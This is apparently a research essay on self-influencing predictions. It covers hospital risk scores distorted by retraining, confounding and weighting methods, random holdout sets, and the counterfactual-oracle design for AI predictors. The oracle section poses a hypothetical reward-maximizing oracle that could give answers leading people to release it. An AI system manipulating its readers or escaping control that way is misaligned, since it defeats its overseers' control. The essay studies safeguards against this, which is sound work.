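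Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate what would happen if hospitals acted on a model that predicted death and then retrained it. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly labels as low-risk, after one retraining. A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8 to 15 percent, so the use of one model can also make a new model less accurate. HealthDay (2023) reported that no method of updating the models worked in every case. The study simulated how clinicians responded to the predictions, so the percentages depend on what Vaid and colleagues assumed about those responses.

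Hospitals can't stop retraining their models, because populations and treatments change. But Liley and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether an old model has become inaccurate because the world has changed or because people acted on its predictions. Hospitals that use plain retraining assume the world has changed. A drop in the score from 27 to 20 could mean that patients are healthier than before, in which case the lower score is correct and treating fewer of them may be sensible.

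One of their suggestions is to use the new score alongside the old one. Clinicians would act on the 27 as before and read the 20 as the risk that remains after they have acted. The 20 is harmful only if someone replaces the old score with it and reads it as the risk for a patient nobody has yet decided to treat.

### Why the untreated patients are the wrong patients

To fix this, Lenert and colleagues proposed something like recording who got treatment and including that in the model. Sperrin and colleagues replied that modelling the interventions directly is not sufficient. The running example shows why this is so even before anyone uses a score.

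Under usual care, clinicians leave 50 of every 100 patients untreated. Of these, 10 are frail and 40 robust, because clinicians treat most of the frail patients. Six of the 10 frail patients (60 percent) and eight of the 40 robust ones (20 percent) fall ill, for a total of 14 out of 50, or 28 percent. If none of the 100 patients were treated, 40 percent would fall ill.

The treated patients' outcomes mislead in the opposite direction. Of these 50 patients, 12 of the 40 frail ones and one of the 10 robust ones fall ill, which is 13 in all, or 26 percent. A model that included treatment as a predictor would estimate that the drug lowers risk from 28 to 26 percent, when it actually halves the risk of everyone who takes it.

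This is confounding, because frailty makes both treatment and illness more likely, so comparing treated with untreated patients partly compares frail patients with robust ones. van Geloven and colleagues note that dropping the treated patients from the data also conditions on treatment. If the New Zealand researchers had restricted their model to people not taking blood pressure medication, they would have got about the same misleading 8 percent for the woman who smokes.

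Restricting the data to people who never start treatment during follow-up adds two errors in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. People who go ten years without a prescription are often those whose blood pressure and cholesterol stayed low, so their outcomes understate the risk the whole group would have faced without treatment. Someone who dies in the first year has had little time to start treatment and is likely to count as never treated, which overstates that risk.

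### Weighting the records

If the records include frailty, statisticians can correct the comparison by inverse probability weighting. They estimate each patient's chance of getting the treatment she got, given her recorded characteristics, and weight her by one divided by that chance. Frail patients had a 20 percent chance of going untreated, so each untreated frail patient counts as five patients. Robust patients had an 80 percent chance of going untreated, so each untreated robust patient counts as 1.25.

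| | Untreated patients | Of whom fall ill | Weight | Patients after weighting | Of whom fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 10 | 6 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Robust | 40 | 8 | 1.25 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | | 100 | 40 |

The weighted group has the same mix of frail and robust patients as the full hundred, and its risk is 40 percent. The same procedure gives a risk of 20 percent for the treated patients, so it also recovers the drug's true effect.

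Treatment that can start at any time is harder to handle. If a woman's cholesterol rises in the third year and her doctor prescribes a statin because of it, her third-year cholesterol is a confounder that an analyst would want to adjust for. But for someone who started statins in year one, third-year cholesterol is partly a result of the drug, and adjusting for it would hide some of the drug's benefit. Ordinary regression therefore gives a biased estimate of the drug's effect whether or not it adjusts for third-year cholesterol. That measurement also isn't available to anyone making a prediction at the start.

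Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, bring in a method from epidemiology for this. A marginal structural model describes how risk would depend on a course of treatment if the patient's changing condition had no bearing on who got it. At each visit k, the analyst estimates the chance that the patient would get the treatment she got (Aₖ = aₖ), and then multiplies across visits to get a weight:

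w = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ = aₖ | earlier treatment, X₀) / P(Aₖ = aₖ | earlier treatment, everything recorded so far)

The denominator corresponds to the 20 and 80 percent above. The numerator, which uses only the information available at the start (X₀), keeps the weights from becoming needlessly extreme. The analyst then fits a model of the outcome to the weighted records, with X₀ and the whole course of treatment as predictors. To get a new patient's untreated risk, she sets treatment to zero at every visit. Later cholesterol readings affect only the weights, so the prediction requires only what the doctor knows on the day it is made.

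In simulations where the true answer was known, the choice of method greatly changed who would get treatment. Sperrin and colleagues generated records of 10,000 patients at a time, with half on treatment at each of two visits and sicker patients more likely to get it. They then supposed that doctors would treat anyone whose predicted risk without treatment was above 40 percent. In one version, the marginal structural model put 29.2 percent of patients above that line, compared with 14.9 percent for a model fitted to patients untreated at the start and 2.9 percent for a model that ignored treatment. Doctors using the model that ignored treatment would have missed nine in ten of the patients who should have got the drug, because earlier patients had benefited from it.

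However, the method had everything it needed in the simulation, because Sperrin and colleagues had included every reason for treatment in the data. For the method to work on real records, someone must have recorded when each patient started treatment and everything that affected both that decision and the outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues add that this usually requires repeated measurements, since doctors respond to the latest reading. The timing of measurements is also a problem, because patients visit more often when they are unwell.

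Weighting can't correct for a reason that nobody wrote down. If the records in the running example omit frailty, every patient appears to have had a 50 percent chance of treatment, every weight is 2, and the estimate is still 28 percent. If the records identify half of the frail patients and list the rest as robust, weighting corrects the estimate only partly, to 33 percent.

The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind. If clinicians treated 49 of the 50 frail patients, the remaining one would have a weight of 50. The estimate of the group's untreated risk would be about 60 percent if that patient fell ill and about 10 percent if not. Once the hospital treats everyone who scores above 25, the records from those years contain no untreated patients above that score, so there is nothing to weight even if the notes on frailty are perfect. A score that clinicians always follow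 therefore removes the data needed to correct for its influence.

Knowledge from outside the records can sometimes replace missing notes. Suppose trials have shown that the drug halves everyone's risk. The treated patients' 26 percent would then have been 52 percent without it. Averaging this with the untreated patients' 28 percent gives an overall risk of 40 percent without the drug, and this estimate doesn't require a record of frailty. Xu and colleagues reasoned similarly when they fixed the effect of statins at its trial value. This reasoning requires a record of who took the drug, and an effect that is the same for everyone.

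### How weighting fared in New Zealand

Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, compared these approaches using the New Zealand cohort that produced the 11 and 8 percent figures, which covers 453,451 people aged 30 to 74 who had a heart-risk assessment between 2004 and 2018. They estimated how changes such as stopping smoking or starting blood pressure drugs would affect a person's five-year risk. They estimated each effect by changing the relevant entry in an ordinary prediction model, by weighting the cohort's own records, and by borrowing the effect from published studies.

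To see who had changed treatment, the researchers needed records of a second visit within two years, which only 110,250 people had. These people were sicker than the rest (29 percent had diabetes, against 5 percent), so the researchers gave extra weight to those who had been unlikely to return. They calculated the treatment weights from age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, family history, smoking, diabetes, irregular heartbeat, blood pressure, cholesterol and other medication, which is more information than many databases hold.

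The table gives each effect as a relative risk. A value of 0.73 means the intervention cuts risk by 27 percent, and a value above 1 means it raises risk. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Intervention | Changing the entry in the model | Weighting the records | Published studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 (0.20–1.20) | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 (0.69–1.62) | 0.73 (0.67–0.81) |
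| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 (0.43–1.58) | 0.75 (0.70–0.81) |

The three approaches roughly agree for smoking. For blood pressure drugs, weighting suggests that the drugs cause heart attacks, although they are known to prevent them. Lin and colleagues call this implausible and almost certainly due to residual confounding, meaning that the weights did not capture all the reasons for prescribing. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain part of the gap. But the estimate for cholesterol drugs errs in the same direction, as we would expect if doctors prescribed to patients who worried them for reasons the database didn't record.

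A doctor who relied on these estimates could be badly misled. The typical patient with untreated high blood pressure had a five-year risk of 3.9 percent. The drug raises that risk to 4.5 percent according to the weighted records, but lowers it to 2.9 percent according to the published effect.

Lin and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with the 3.9 figure. They used it as the risk without treatment, but it is a usual-care risk, because many of the people whose data the model was built on later started treatment. Making the same assumption in the running example would give a risk of 27 percent without the drug and 13.5 percent with it, when the correct figures are 40 and 20.

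### Is leaked influence a kind of confounding?

AI systems increasingly learn from records that earlier predictions have shaped. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) calls such records "AI-shaped trajectories". In its main example, a shop's forecasting system predicts that a product will run out, the shop restocks early, and sales stay level. Someone who later reads the sales figures can't tell whether demand was steady or the restocking averted a shortage. An AI agent that stores the episode in memory may treat the level sales as a fact about customers and reuse it in many later decisions.

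Xie and colleagues describe the sales record as "causally confounded", which is only partly right as epidemiologists use the term. Confounding requires a common cause, as when frailty leads to both treatment and illness. The forecast instead starts a causal chain, prompting restocking, which keeps sales level. The level sales are therefore a real effect of the forecast, just as the 20 percent in year 2 is a real effect of the score.

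Randomisation distinguishes confounding from leaked influence. If a hospital decided at random which clinicians see the score, the patients with and without it would be alike on average, so there would be no confounding. The score would still lower the risk of the patients whose clinicians saw it from 27 to 20 percent, and anyone who retrained on those patients would still get 20. The influence remains, but randomising makes it measurable. Pairing confounding with leaked influence is therefore inexact, and it suggests the wrong remedy. Better notes on frailty would correct the 28 percent but wouldn't change a score retrained on year 2, because that score accurately estimates a different quantity.

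Both problems arise in AI, often in the same data. When a published forecast moves a share price and a later model trains on that price, a causal chain links the forecast to the model. If every past forecast was public, reweighting the price history can't show what prices would have followed unpublished forecasts, because the history contains no such cases.

True confounding appears when people choose which questions to ask. Imagine a banking regulator who consults an oracle about the ten banks that worry her but not about ninety sound ones. Five of the ten would fail if she did nothing, and the oracle's answers help her save four of them. One of the ninety sound banks also fails. The records show a failure rate of 10 percent with the oracle and about 1 percent without it, so consulting it looks harmful. The problems that worried her prompted her questions and also caused much of the risk,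 as past high blood pressure probably led to both medication and higher risk for the women in New Zealand. An analyst could correct for this with a record of what worried her, provided she sometimes didn't ask about banks that worried her just as much.

An earlier output can also be a common cause of a new model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail leads journalists to write about the bank and depositors to withdraw their money. A new model trained on news stories and bank failures will learn that such stories precede failures. The old forecast confounds that relation, so leaked influence is a form of confounding here. The new model may predict well as long as the old forecaster keeps publishing. It will go wrong if that forecaster shuts down, or if someone uses it to estimate what would happen if newspapers didn't run the stories. Training on a fixed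 dataset doesn't prevent this if the old forecasts had already shaped the events in it.

The shop's restocking system acts on its forecast, and the forecast depends only on past sales, so a complete log would contain every reason for every order. Doctors' notes rarely contain every reason for a treatment. But an automated system with a fixed rule always places the same order after the same sales history. The log then never shows what would have happened under a different order after that history, so positivity fails. Clinical records contain some variation in treatment because doctors disagree.

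Xie and colleagues want each entry in such a log to include the time, the data available, the model version, the forecast, the rule for acting on it, the action, any human override or other context, and the outcome. They accept that this only makes the intervention visible. Estimating its effect requires further assumptions about how the process evolves, or deliberate variation in what the system does. Even a perfect log of a public oracle's outputs would omit most of what matters, because the people who act on its answers don't share their reasons. There is also usually no trial that provides an effect estimate, as there is for statins, unless someone has already run one by withholding answers at random.

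### Learning from a world that has reacted

Two recent papers work out how much a learner can infer from data that its own outputs have altered. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) study models that are repeatedly deployed and retrained, and seek confidence intervals for the point at which retraining would leave the model unchanged, which corresponds to the self-consistent score.

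Errors carry over from one round to the next. Among the patients whose scores settled near 36.7, if chance error in the first sample produced a score of 46 instead of 50, doctors would treat slightly fewer patients, and the true risk in the next round would be 32 percent instead of 30. A second score fitted to unlimited data would still be off by two points. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the sampling error in the latest round. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such intervals were reliable for the latest round's own target but missed the settled value far more often than they should have.

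One of those experiments involves a language model system with a router, the component that determines which responses the system samples. Those responses become training data for the next version of the router, so the feedback happens inside the system without any human reader. To correct the intervals, Gao and colleagues must estimate how sensitive the data are to the deployed model, which they do by perturbing what the system deploys. Their method then gives valid intervals for the self-consistent value, which helps someone who wants to know where retraining leads. But a doctor who needs the untreated risk of those patients would get a valid interval around 36.7, when their untreated risk is 50.

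*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on people who reacted to it will perform on a wider population that also reacts. In its example, a German employment agency predicts who will stay out of work for long and offers those people training. The agency might test the model in Bavaria before using it nationwide. In the worst case, the people in the test behave as predicted while the rest of the country does the opposite, so the test data make the model look better than it is.

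The paper proves limits on how large this gap can be and illustrates them with German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. It also shows how retraining on the altered sample can tighten these limits. But the limits loosen as the agency assigns more people to training, so Rodemann and colleagues describe a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. The hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 25 percent is at one end of this trade-off, because it prevents the most illness but learns nothing about how those patients would have fared without treatment.

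These are worst-case limits, so the actual error may be much smaller. The limits also depend on the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour because of a prediction. An employment agency can count the people it sent for training, but nobody has a list of the investors, depositors and journalists who acted differently because of a public forecast.

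## How does withholding some predictions at random recover the missing world?

If every past forecast was public, no analysis of the records can show what would have happened without one. A hospital or an AI developer can create the missing records by keeping randomly chosen predictions secret and learning only from what happens in those cases.

### Patients without a score

Liley and colleagues raised this idea briefly in their analysis of retraining. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, develops it for a score called ASPRE, which uses measurements from an early ultrasound scan to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors prefer to give it only to women who need it.

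Their example, which they describe as somewhat exaggerated, concerns a group of women with the same measurements. Under normal care, in which some of them take aspirin anyway, 60 percent develop pre-eclampsia. If doctors gave aspirin to all or nearly all of these women because of the score, only 2 percent would develop it. A score refitted to those outcomes would put their risk at about 2 percent. Doctors who trusted the new score might then pay these women less attention than they would with no score, and the risk could rise to 70 percent.

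To avoid this, the hospital picks some women at random shortly before it updates the score. Nobody calculates a score for these women, and their doctors treat them according to best practice, which may include giving aspirin. The hospital waits to see which of them develop pre-eclampsia, then fits the new score to their data alone. Their risk is still 60 percent, so the new score is 60 percent and doctors keep giving aspirin to women like them. Before the next update, the hospital picks a new holdout set.

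The same procedure would stop the yearly alternation between 27 and 20 percent in the running example. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients from that group each year and withholds the score for 100 of them. About 27 of those 100 fall ill. Clinicians treat all of the other 900, and about 180 of them fall ill. If the hospital retrained on all 1,000 patients, the score would be 20.7 percent, below the 25 percent cut-off, and clinicians would go back to their own judgement. Retraining on only the 100 would, apart from chance variation, give 27 percent again, so clinicians would keep treating everyone who has a score. About 207 patients would fall ill each year, compared with an average of 235 under plain retraining and 270 with no score.

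Unlike plain retraining, the holdout set also shows whether the patients or their ordinary care have changed. If the risk among held-out patients fell from 27 to 22 percent, this year's scores could not have caused the fall by guiding their treatment, because those scores were withheld. The fall would have to come from a change in the patients or their ordinary care, and the score should come down.

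Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention a simpler fix that some of them had used before, which is to keep the higher of the old score and the refitted one. In the running example, this would keep the score at 27. But they say the method doesn't generalise, and a score that can only rise will be too high once patients really become healthier.

A holdout set doesn't require a record of what the score led doctors to do. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) consider this a major advantage in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, because most UK healthcare settings lack the systems to keep such a record. They give the example of EuroSCORE II, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Hospitals can't record exactly how much the score influenced a decision to operate, because nobody can say.

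The hospital has to create the holdout set deliberately. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who received a score and then went untreated are no substitute. Their doctors usually had reasons for not treating them, so using these patients would bring back the confounding problem.

For the same reason, the choice of patients has to be random. Chislett and colleagues consider asking for volunteers, which would give patients more say but would probably produce an unrepresentative sample. Suppose robust patients in the running example were more willing to volunteer and made up three-quarters of the holdout set. The set's average risk would be 22.5 percent (0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 36), the new score would fall below the cut-off, and clinicians would stop treating everyone. Another option is to hold out whole hospitals chosen at random, so that all the patients in a hospital get the same standard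 of care, but a few hospitals may not represent the country well.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and tries to maximize its reward. At least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and it would then collect the highest reward possible. Always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to give such an answer, but it would also remove any incentive to give a useful one.

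Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by grading the oracle only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually, the designers give the oracle zero reward and shut it down before people read the answer. On the remaining occasions, called erasure events, the answer goes to an automated system that keeps it from everyone. This system waits until the outcome is known, looks it up in a source the designers specified beforehand, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The grading has to be automatic because a human grader would have to read the answer.

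| | Holdout set | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| When the random choice happens | Before anyone calculates a score | After the oracle has answered |
| What people do in the hidden cases | Treat patients by usual care | Whatever they would do without the answer |
| What the hidden outcomes are for | Fitting the next score | Grading the hidden answer |
| What happens in the other cases | Clinicians use the score, and the refit leaves out the outcomes | People read the answer, and the oracle gets zero reward |

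The hospital doesn't need the old score for held-out patients, because it will fit a new score to their outcomes. If it wants to check the old score's accuracy, it can calculate that score afterwards from the patients' records, since a fixed formula gives the same number whether or not anyone will read it. But the oracle has to answer every time, because the automated system grades its answer. It also has to answer before the draw, because a capable oracle might answer differently if it knew people would read its answer.

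### The identity behind both procedures

In the notation introduced earlier, S is 0 when nobody sees the prediction, and Yˢ⁼⁰ is the outcome in that case. The hospital wants to know P(Yˢ⁼⁰ = 1 | X), the usual-care risk for all patients with characteristics X. It can observe P(Y = 1 | S = 0, X), the rate of illness among held-out patients with those characteristics. If the choice of patients is random, these are equal:

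P(Y = 1 | S = 0, X) = P(Yˢ⁼⁰ = 1 | S = 0, X) = P(Yˢ⁼⁰ = 1 | X)

The first equality follows from consistency, which means that if nobody saw a patient's score, her observed outcome is the one she would have when nobody sees it. The second follows from exchangeability, which holds because the random draw is independent of a patient's prospects. The left-hand side is defined only if the hospital holds out some patients with characteristics X, a condition called positivity.

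This argument holds even if nobody has recorded which patients are frail. Half of the whole group is frail, so about half of the held-out patients are too. Weighting, by contrast, could balance frail and robust patients only if the notes identified them.

An oracle usually forecasts a quantity, F, such as a company's profit. Let E be the erasure event and 𝔼 the expected value, meaning the average over everything that might happen. The same two steps give:

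𝔼(F | E) = 𝔼(Fˢ⁼⁰ | E) = 𝔼(Fˢ⁼⁰)

The average result on occasions when the answer is hidden is therefore the average result in the world where nobody reads it.

Withholding predictions at random also lets a hospital measure their influence. Chislett and colleagues compare a randomly chosen holdout set to the control arm of a clinical trial in which the treatment is the score. In the running example, the difference in outcomes between the held-out patients and the others would be the score's seven-point benefit. Chislett and colleagues want holdout sets mainly for updating scores, but a hospital that has one can make this measurement with little extra effort.

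### Why the best answer is the unread one

The identity shows what the hidden cases have in common with the unread world, but it doesn't explain why an oracle that only maximizes reward would report 𝔼(F | E). The reason depends on how the automated system grades the oracle's answers.

If the oracle's answer is o, its reward is

R = I_E × Score(F, o)

where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for an answer is the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. The probability of erasure is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the same whether the designers hide one in ten or one in a thousand.

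This requires that the oracle can't influence the draw. Suppose its grade is minus the squared error, so the best possible grade is zero. The oracle also gets zero whenever people read its answer, so if it could influence the draw, it would avoid being graded.

The score must be a proper scoring rule. For a quantity like profit, this means a rule whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of F. Minus the squared error is an example. Suppose a company's unread profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, so its expected value is 6. A forecast of 6 is always off by 2, so the average squared error is 4. A forecast of 8 is exactly right half the time and off by 4 the other half, for an average of 8. In general, if m is the expected value given erasure,

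average squared error = Var(F | E) + (m − o)²

The first term is the variance of the result, which the oracle can't change by giving a different answer. The second term is zero only if o = m, so the oracle does best by reporting m.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for many such rules. Take any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and let

Score(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

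where g′ is the slope of g. The expected score for answer o is then the height, at the point m, of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. A graph that curves upwards lies above all the lines that touch it, except at the point of contact. The highest expected score is therefore g(m), which the oracle gets only by answering m. With g(o) = o², this rule is the same as minus the squared error, apart from a term F² that the oracle's answer doesn't affect.

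All of this assumes that m doesn't depend on the oracle's answer. In an erasure event it doesn't, because nobody has read the answer. If people had read it, a different answer could change F, and the oracle might get a better score by reporting something other than its honest expectation, as the forecaster did by understating how well treatment A worked.

Grading the public answers as well as the hidden ones would lose this advantage. For example, the company earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast, and 4.2 plus 60 percent of the forecast if people do. If the designers hid one answer in ten but graded all ten by squared error, the forecast with the smallest average error would be about 8.7. The company would earn 6 when the forecast was hidden and about 9.4 when it was public, so the forecast would be wrong in both cases.

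Designers can also ask several questions at once, adding up the scores for the answers and using a single random draw to hide all of the answers or none. They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how probable it is, but squared error doesn't work for this. The oracle could get a perfect score by naming an outcome that was sure not to happen and giving it a probability of zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by using their recipe with a function g that is increasing as well as convex. An honest answer about an outcome with probability p then has an expected score of g(p), which is highest for the most likely outcome.

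### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the 26 invented companies mentioned earlier. If nobody reads the forecast, company i earns 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If the forecast is public, the company earns 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. The oracle is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It makes its forecast from the company's identity alone and learns only from erased episodes.

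The squared error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, so the trained network forecasts a profit of 6 for company 20, which is correct only if nobody reads the forecast.

The error on public forecasts did not go to zero, and the rules of the experiment determine its final size. Let h be a company's hidden profit. Once the network has learned to forecast h, a public forecast of h leads to a profit of 1.3h, so the forecast is too low by 0.3h and the squared error is 0.09h². If the oracle gets questions about all the companies equally often, h² averages 212.5 over the values from 0 to 25, and the mean squared error settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. The largest companies account for most of this error. The biggest earns 32.5 after a public forecast of 25, a squared error of 56.25.

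More of the same training would not reduce this error, because the network already predicts its training target correctly, but training on the public outcomes would. The error on a public forecast p is 0.7h − 0.4p, which is zero when p is 1.75 times h. For the biggest company, that forecast would be 43.75 and would come true, but 18.75 of the profit would be due to the forecast itself.

This example is fairly harmless, because each company has only one self-consistent forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* covers cases with several self-consistent forecasts, where a forecaster graded on what happens after its forecast is published has a reason to prefer one to another. The counterfactual oracle has no such reason, because it is graded on the profit a company makes when the forecast is hidden, which doesn't depend on the forecast.

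An investor who wants to know the actual profit could correct the oracle's forecasts. When past forecasts were public, the profit came out 30 percent above the forecast, so she could multiply a forecast of 6 by 1.3 and expect 7.8. She would have to keep that figure private, because publishing it would raise the profit to 8.88.

The experiment shows that a network trained on episodes where its prediction was erased learns to predict what happens when no one reads the prediction. It can't show whether the design would restrain a dangerous oracle, because the network's only input is a company's identity, from which it cannot infer that its forecasts influence anyone.

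### Ordinary training on randomly chosen cases

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the counterfactual oracle closely resembles supervised learning, a standard method in which a system learns from examples that come with the correct answer, called the label. Here the label is what actually happened, and an erasure event means that the designers have selected the current case as a training example.

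On Dai's account, the oracle's answer must not influence the label, so it has to stay in a protected system until it is compared with the label. People may look at the question, just as clinicians can examine a held-out patient. The oracle also keeps learning while in use, so it can adjust as the world changes, and it trains on a random selection of the cases that come up.

In this form, the oracle closely resembles the hospital's holdout procedure. Statisticians often predict yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which chooses the coefficients that give the best average logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. A hospital that fits such a model to its held-out patients therefore also seeks the predictions that score best on cases where the prediction was hidden. Given enough patients and a flexible enough model, it will find P(Y = 1 | S = 0, X).

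Dai takes the point about random selection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who makes it in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally collect labelled data, train a system and then deploy it. The cases it meets in use may gradually become different from the ones it trained on, or a pattern in the training data may turn out to be a coincidence. Christiano's remedy is to label a random sample of live cases and to draw the sample only after the system has dealt with them. If the system can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the rest. (Whether a capable system would go on behaving the same way in both is a further question.)

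Christiano expects this to be overkill in most cases and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training data. He finds the extreme version useful for thinking about very powerful systems because it suggests that some familiar problems with training data need not get worse as systems improve.

Two more recent proposals from Bengio and colleagues aim for a similar kind of safety without hiding any answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which cites Armstrong and O'Rourke, proposes only that the system suppose its output is deleted. The consequence-invariant training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows no feedback from deployed outputs. The counterfactual oracle gets such feedback, but only on answers that nobody read, so it can keep up with a changing world. A predictor with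 a fixed dataset would eventually need newer data, which could contain the effects of its earlier answers.

### Telling the predictor that nobody will read its answer

The design doesn't depend on rewards. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adapts it to a system that receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Sometimes the designers erase the prediction and add a special message, e, to the series. The system's task is always to give the best prediction of the next observation assuming that e has just appeared, even when people will read the prediction.

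For this to work, the next observation must be independent of the prediction whenever an erasure occurs. If h is the history so far, and p and p′ are any two predictions the system might make,

P(next observation | h, e, p) = P(next observation | h, e, p′)

Armstrong argues that this makes the prediction easier to interpret than a self-consistent one. Finding a self-consistent prediction requires knowing how the world would respond to each possible announcement. The erased prediction describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it, so its definition isn't circular.

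A hospital could do something similar by fitting one model to all its patients, with an entry for whether clinicians saw the score, and then setting that entry to "no" for every prediction. Changing the blood pressure medication entry for the New Zealand woman was misleading because doctors had prescribed the drug for reasons the model left out. Here, a random draw decided which patients had a score, so the change would avoid that problem.

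Armstrong also suggests comparing the system's predictions with and without e to see how much a prediction could manipulate events. For the company that earns 6 when nobody reads the forecast, this means comparing 6 with the self-consistent 10.5. The difference shows how much influence the forecast could have, but not whether that influence is bad. In the running example, the corresponding gap is the benefit of the score. The designers would also have to be careful with the prediction made without e, since it could come true because people read it.

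Erased cases might even help with Heitzig's method, which gives a set of probabilities as its answer. The method starts from the probability of the event if the oracle declines to answer, which Heitzig takes as given. In the startup example, the designers could estimate that probability from similar cases in which they erased the answer at random. These cases would be a better guide than the oracle's own refusals, because investors might take a refusal as a bad sign.

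### What held-out patients reveal about the untreated risk

Hiding predictions at random recovers the risk under usual care, not the untreated risk, because held-out patients can still get treatment. Chislett and colleagues therefore define the score as the risk under typical practice without a prediction model. The 60 percent in the ASPRE example is also a usual-care risk, since some of the women were taking aspirin. The women's untreated risk would be higher if the aspirin was helping.

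Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues intend the score to help decide whether to do more than standard practice, and the risk under usual care suits that purpose. To measure the untreated risk directly, the hospital would have to withhold the drug itself, which is much harder to justify than withholding a prediction.

A holdout set can still help to estimate the untreated risk. Once clinicians treat everyone who scores above 25 percent, the only untreated patients with such scores are in the holdout set. The random draw doesn't remove the confounding between treatment and frailty, but if the notes record who was frail, the hospital can weight these patients as before and arrive at 40 percent.

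The designers of an oracle face the same limit. In the banking example, erasing more answers would only give a more precise estimate of the bank's 5 percent chance of failing while the regulator's staff keep watch. To estimate its chance of failing if the staff left it alone, the designers would need cases in which the staff did not step in, and a way to adjust for their reasons for not doing so.

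## Why must the withheld case sometimes happen, and what does it cost?

Random withholding can teach us about a kind of patient or question only if predictions of that kind are sometimes withheld. This requirement is called positivity, and it can fail in two ways. The case we need may never occur in some group, as when a hospital treats everyone who scores above 25 percent. Or it may occur too rarely to be of much use, as when clinicians leave only one frail patient in fifty untreated.

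If every high-scoring patient is treated, another ten years of records will add no untreated ones. More records help only if the case sometimes occurs, and if it is rare, collecting enough of them may take decades. An analyst can still estimate the risk for high-scoring patients without treatment by fitting a curve to untreated patients with lower scores and extending it upwards. But that estimate depends on the shape of the curve, and no patient's outcome could show it to be wrong.

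### Life support after cardiac arrest

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a 62-year-old called Hans, whose heart stops, leaving his brain without oxygen. Doctors restart his heart, but he stays in a coma, and tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. According to the article, this can be a very reasonable decision. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because he dies whether it was right or wrong.

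Suppose that 5 percent of patients with a certain test result would wake up if they stayed on life support, and that doctors withdraw it from 98 percent of them. Out of 200 such patients, four stay on support. There is an 81 percent chance that none of the four wakes up, in which case all 200 patients die and the test seems to predict death perfectly. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one patient wake up, researchers would need 59 who stayed on support, which means following about 2,950 patients with that test result. If doctors withdrew support from every patient, following more of them would never show that some could have woken up.

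Practice can come close to this. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a retrospective German study, found that doctors stopped life support for most or nearly all patients with a poor or very likely poor prognosis. They also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. They used a Pittsburgh registry of 2,391 people who were unresponsive after resuscitation between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital, and 340 either became brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The researchers classed the other 1,431 outcomes as uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these patients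 because of a poor neurological prognosis. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers counted their outcomes as uncertain because doctors might have held back some treatments.

Thirty-eight experts reviewed these 1,431 cases in groups of three or four. They looked at the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more information from the patient's records. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

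| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | Every expert put it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5 percent or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10 percent or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

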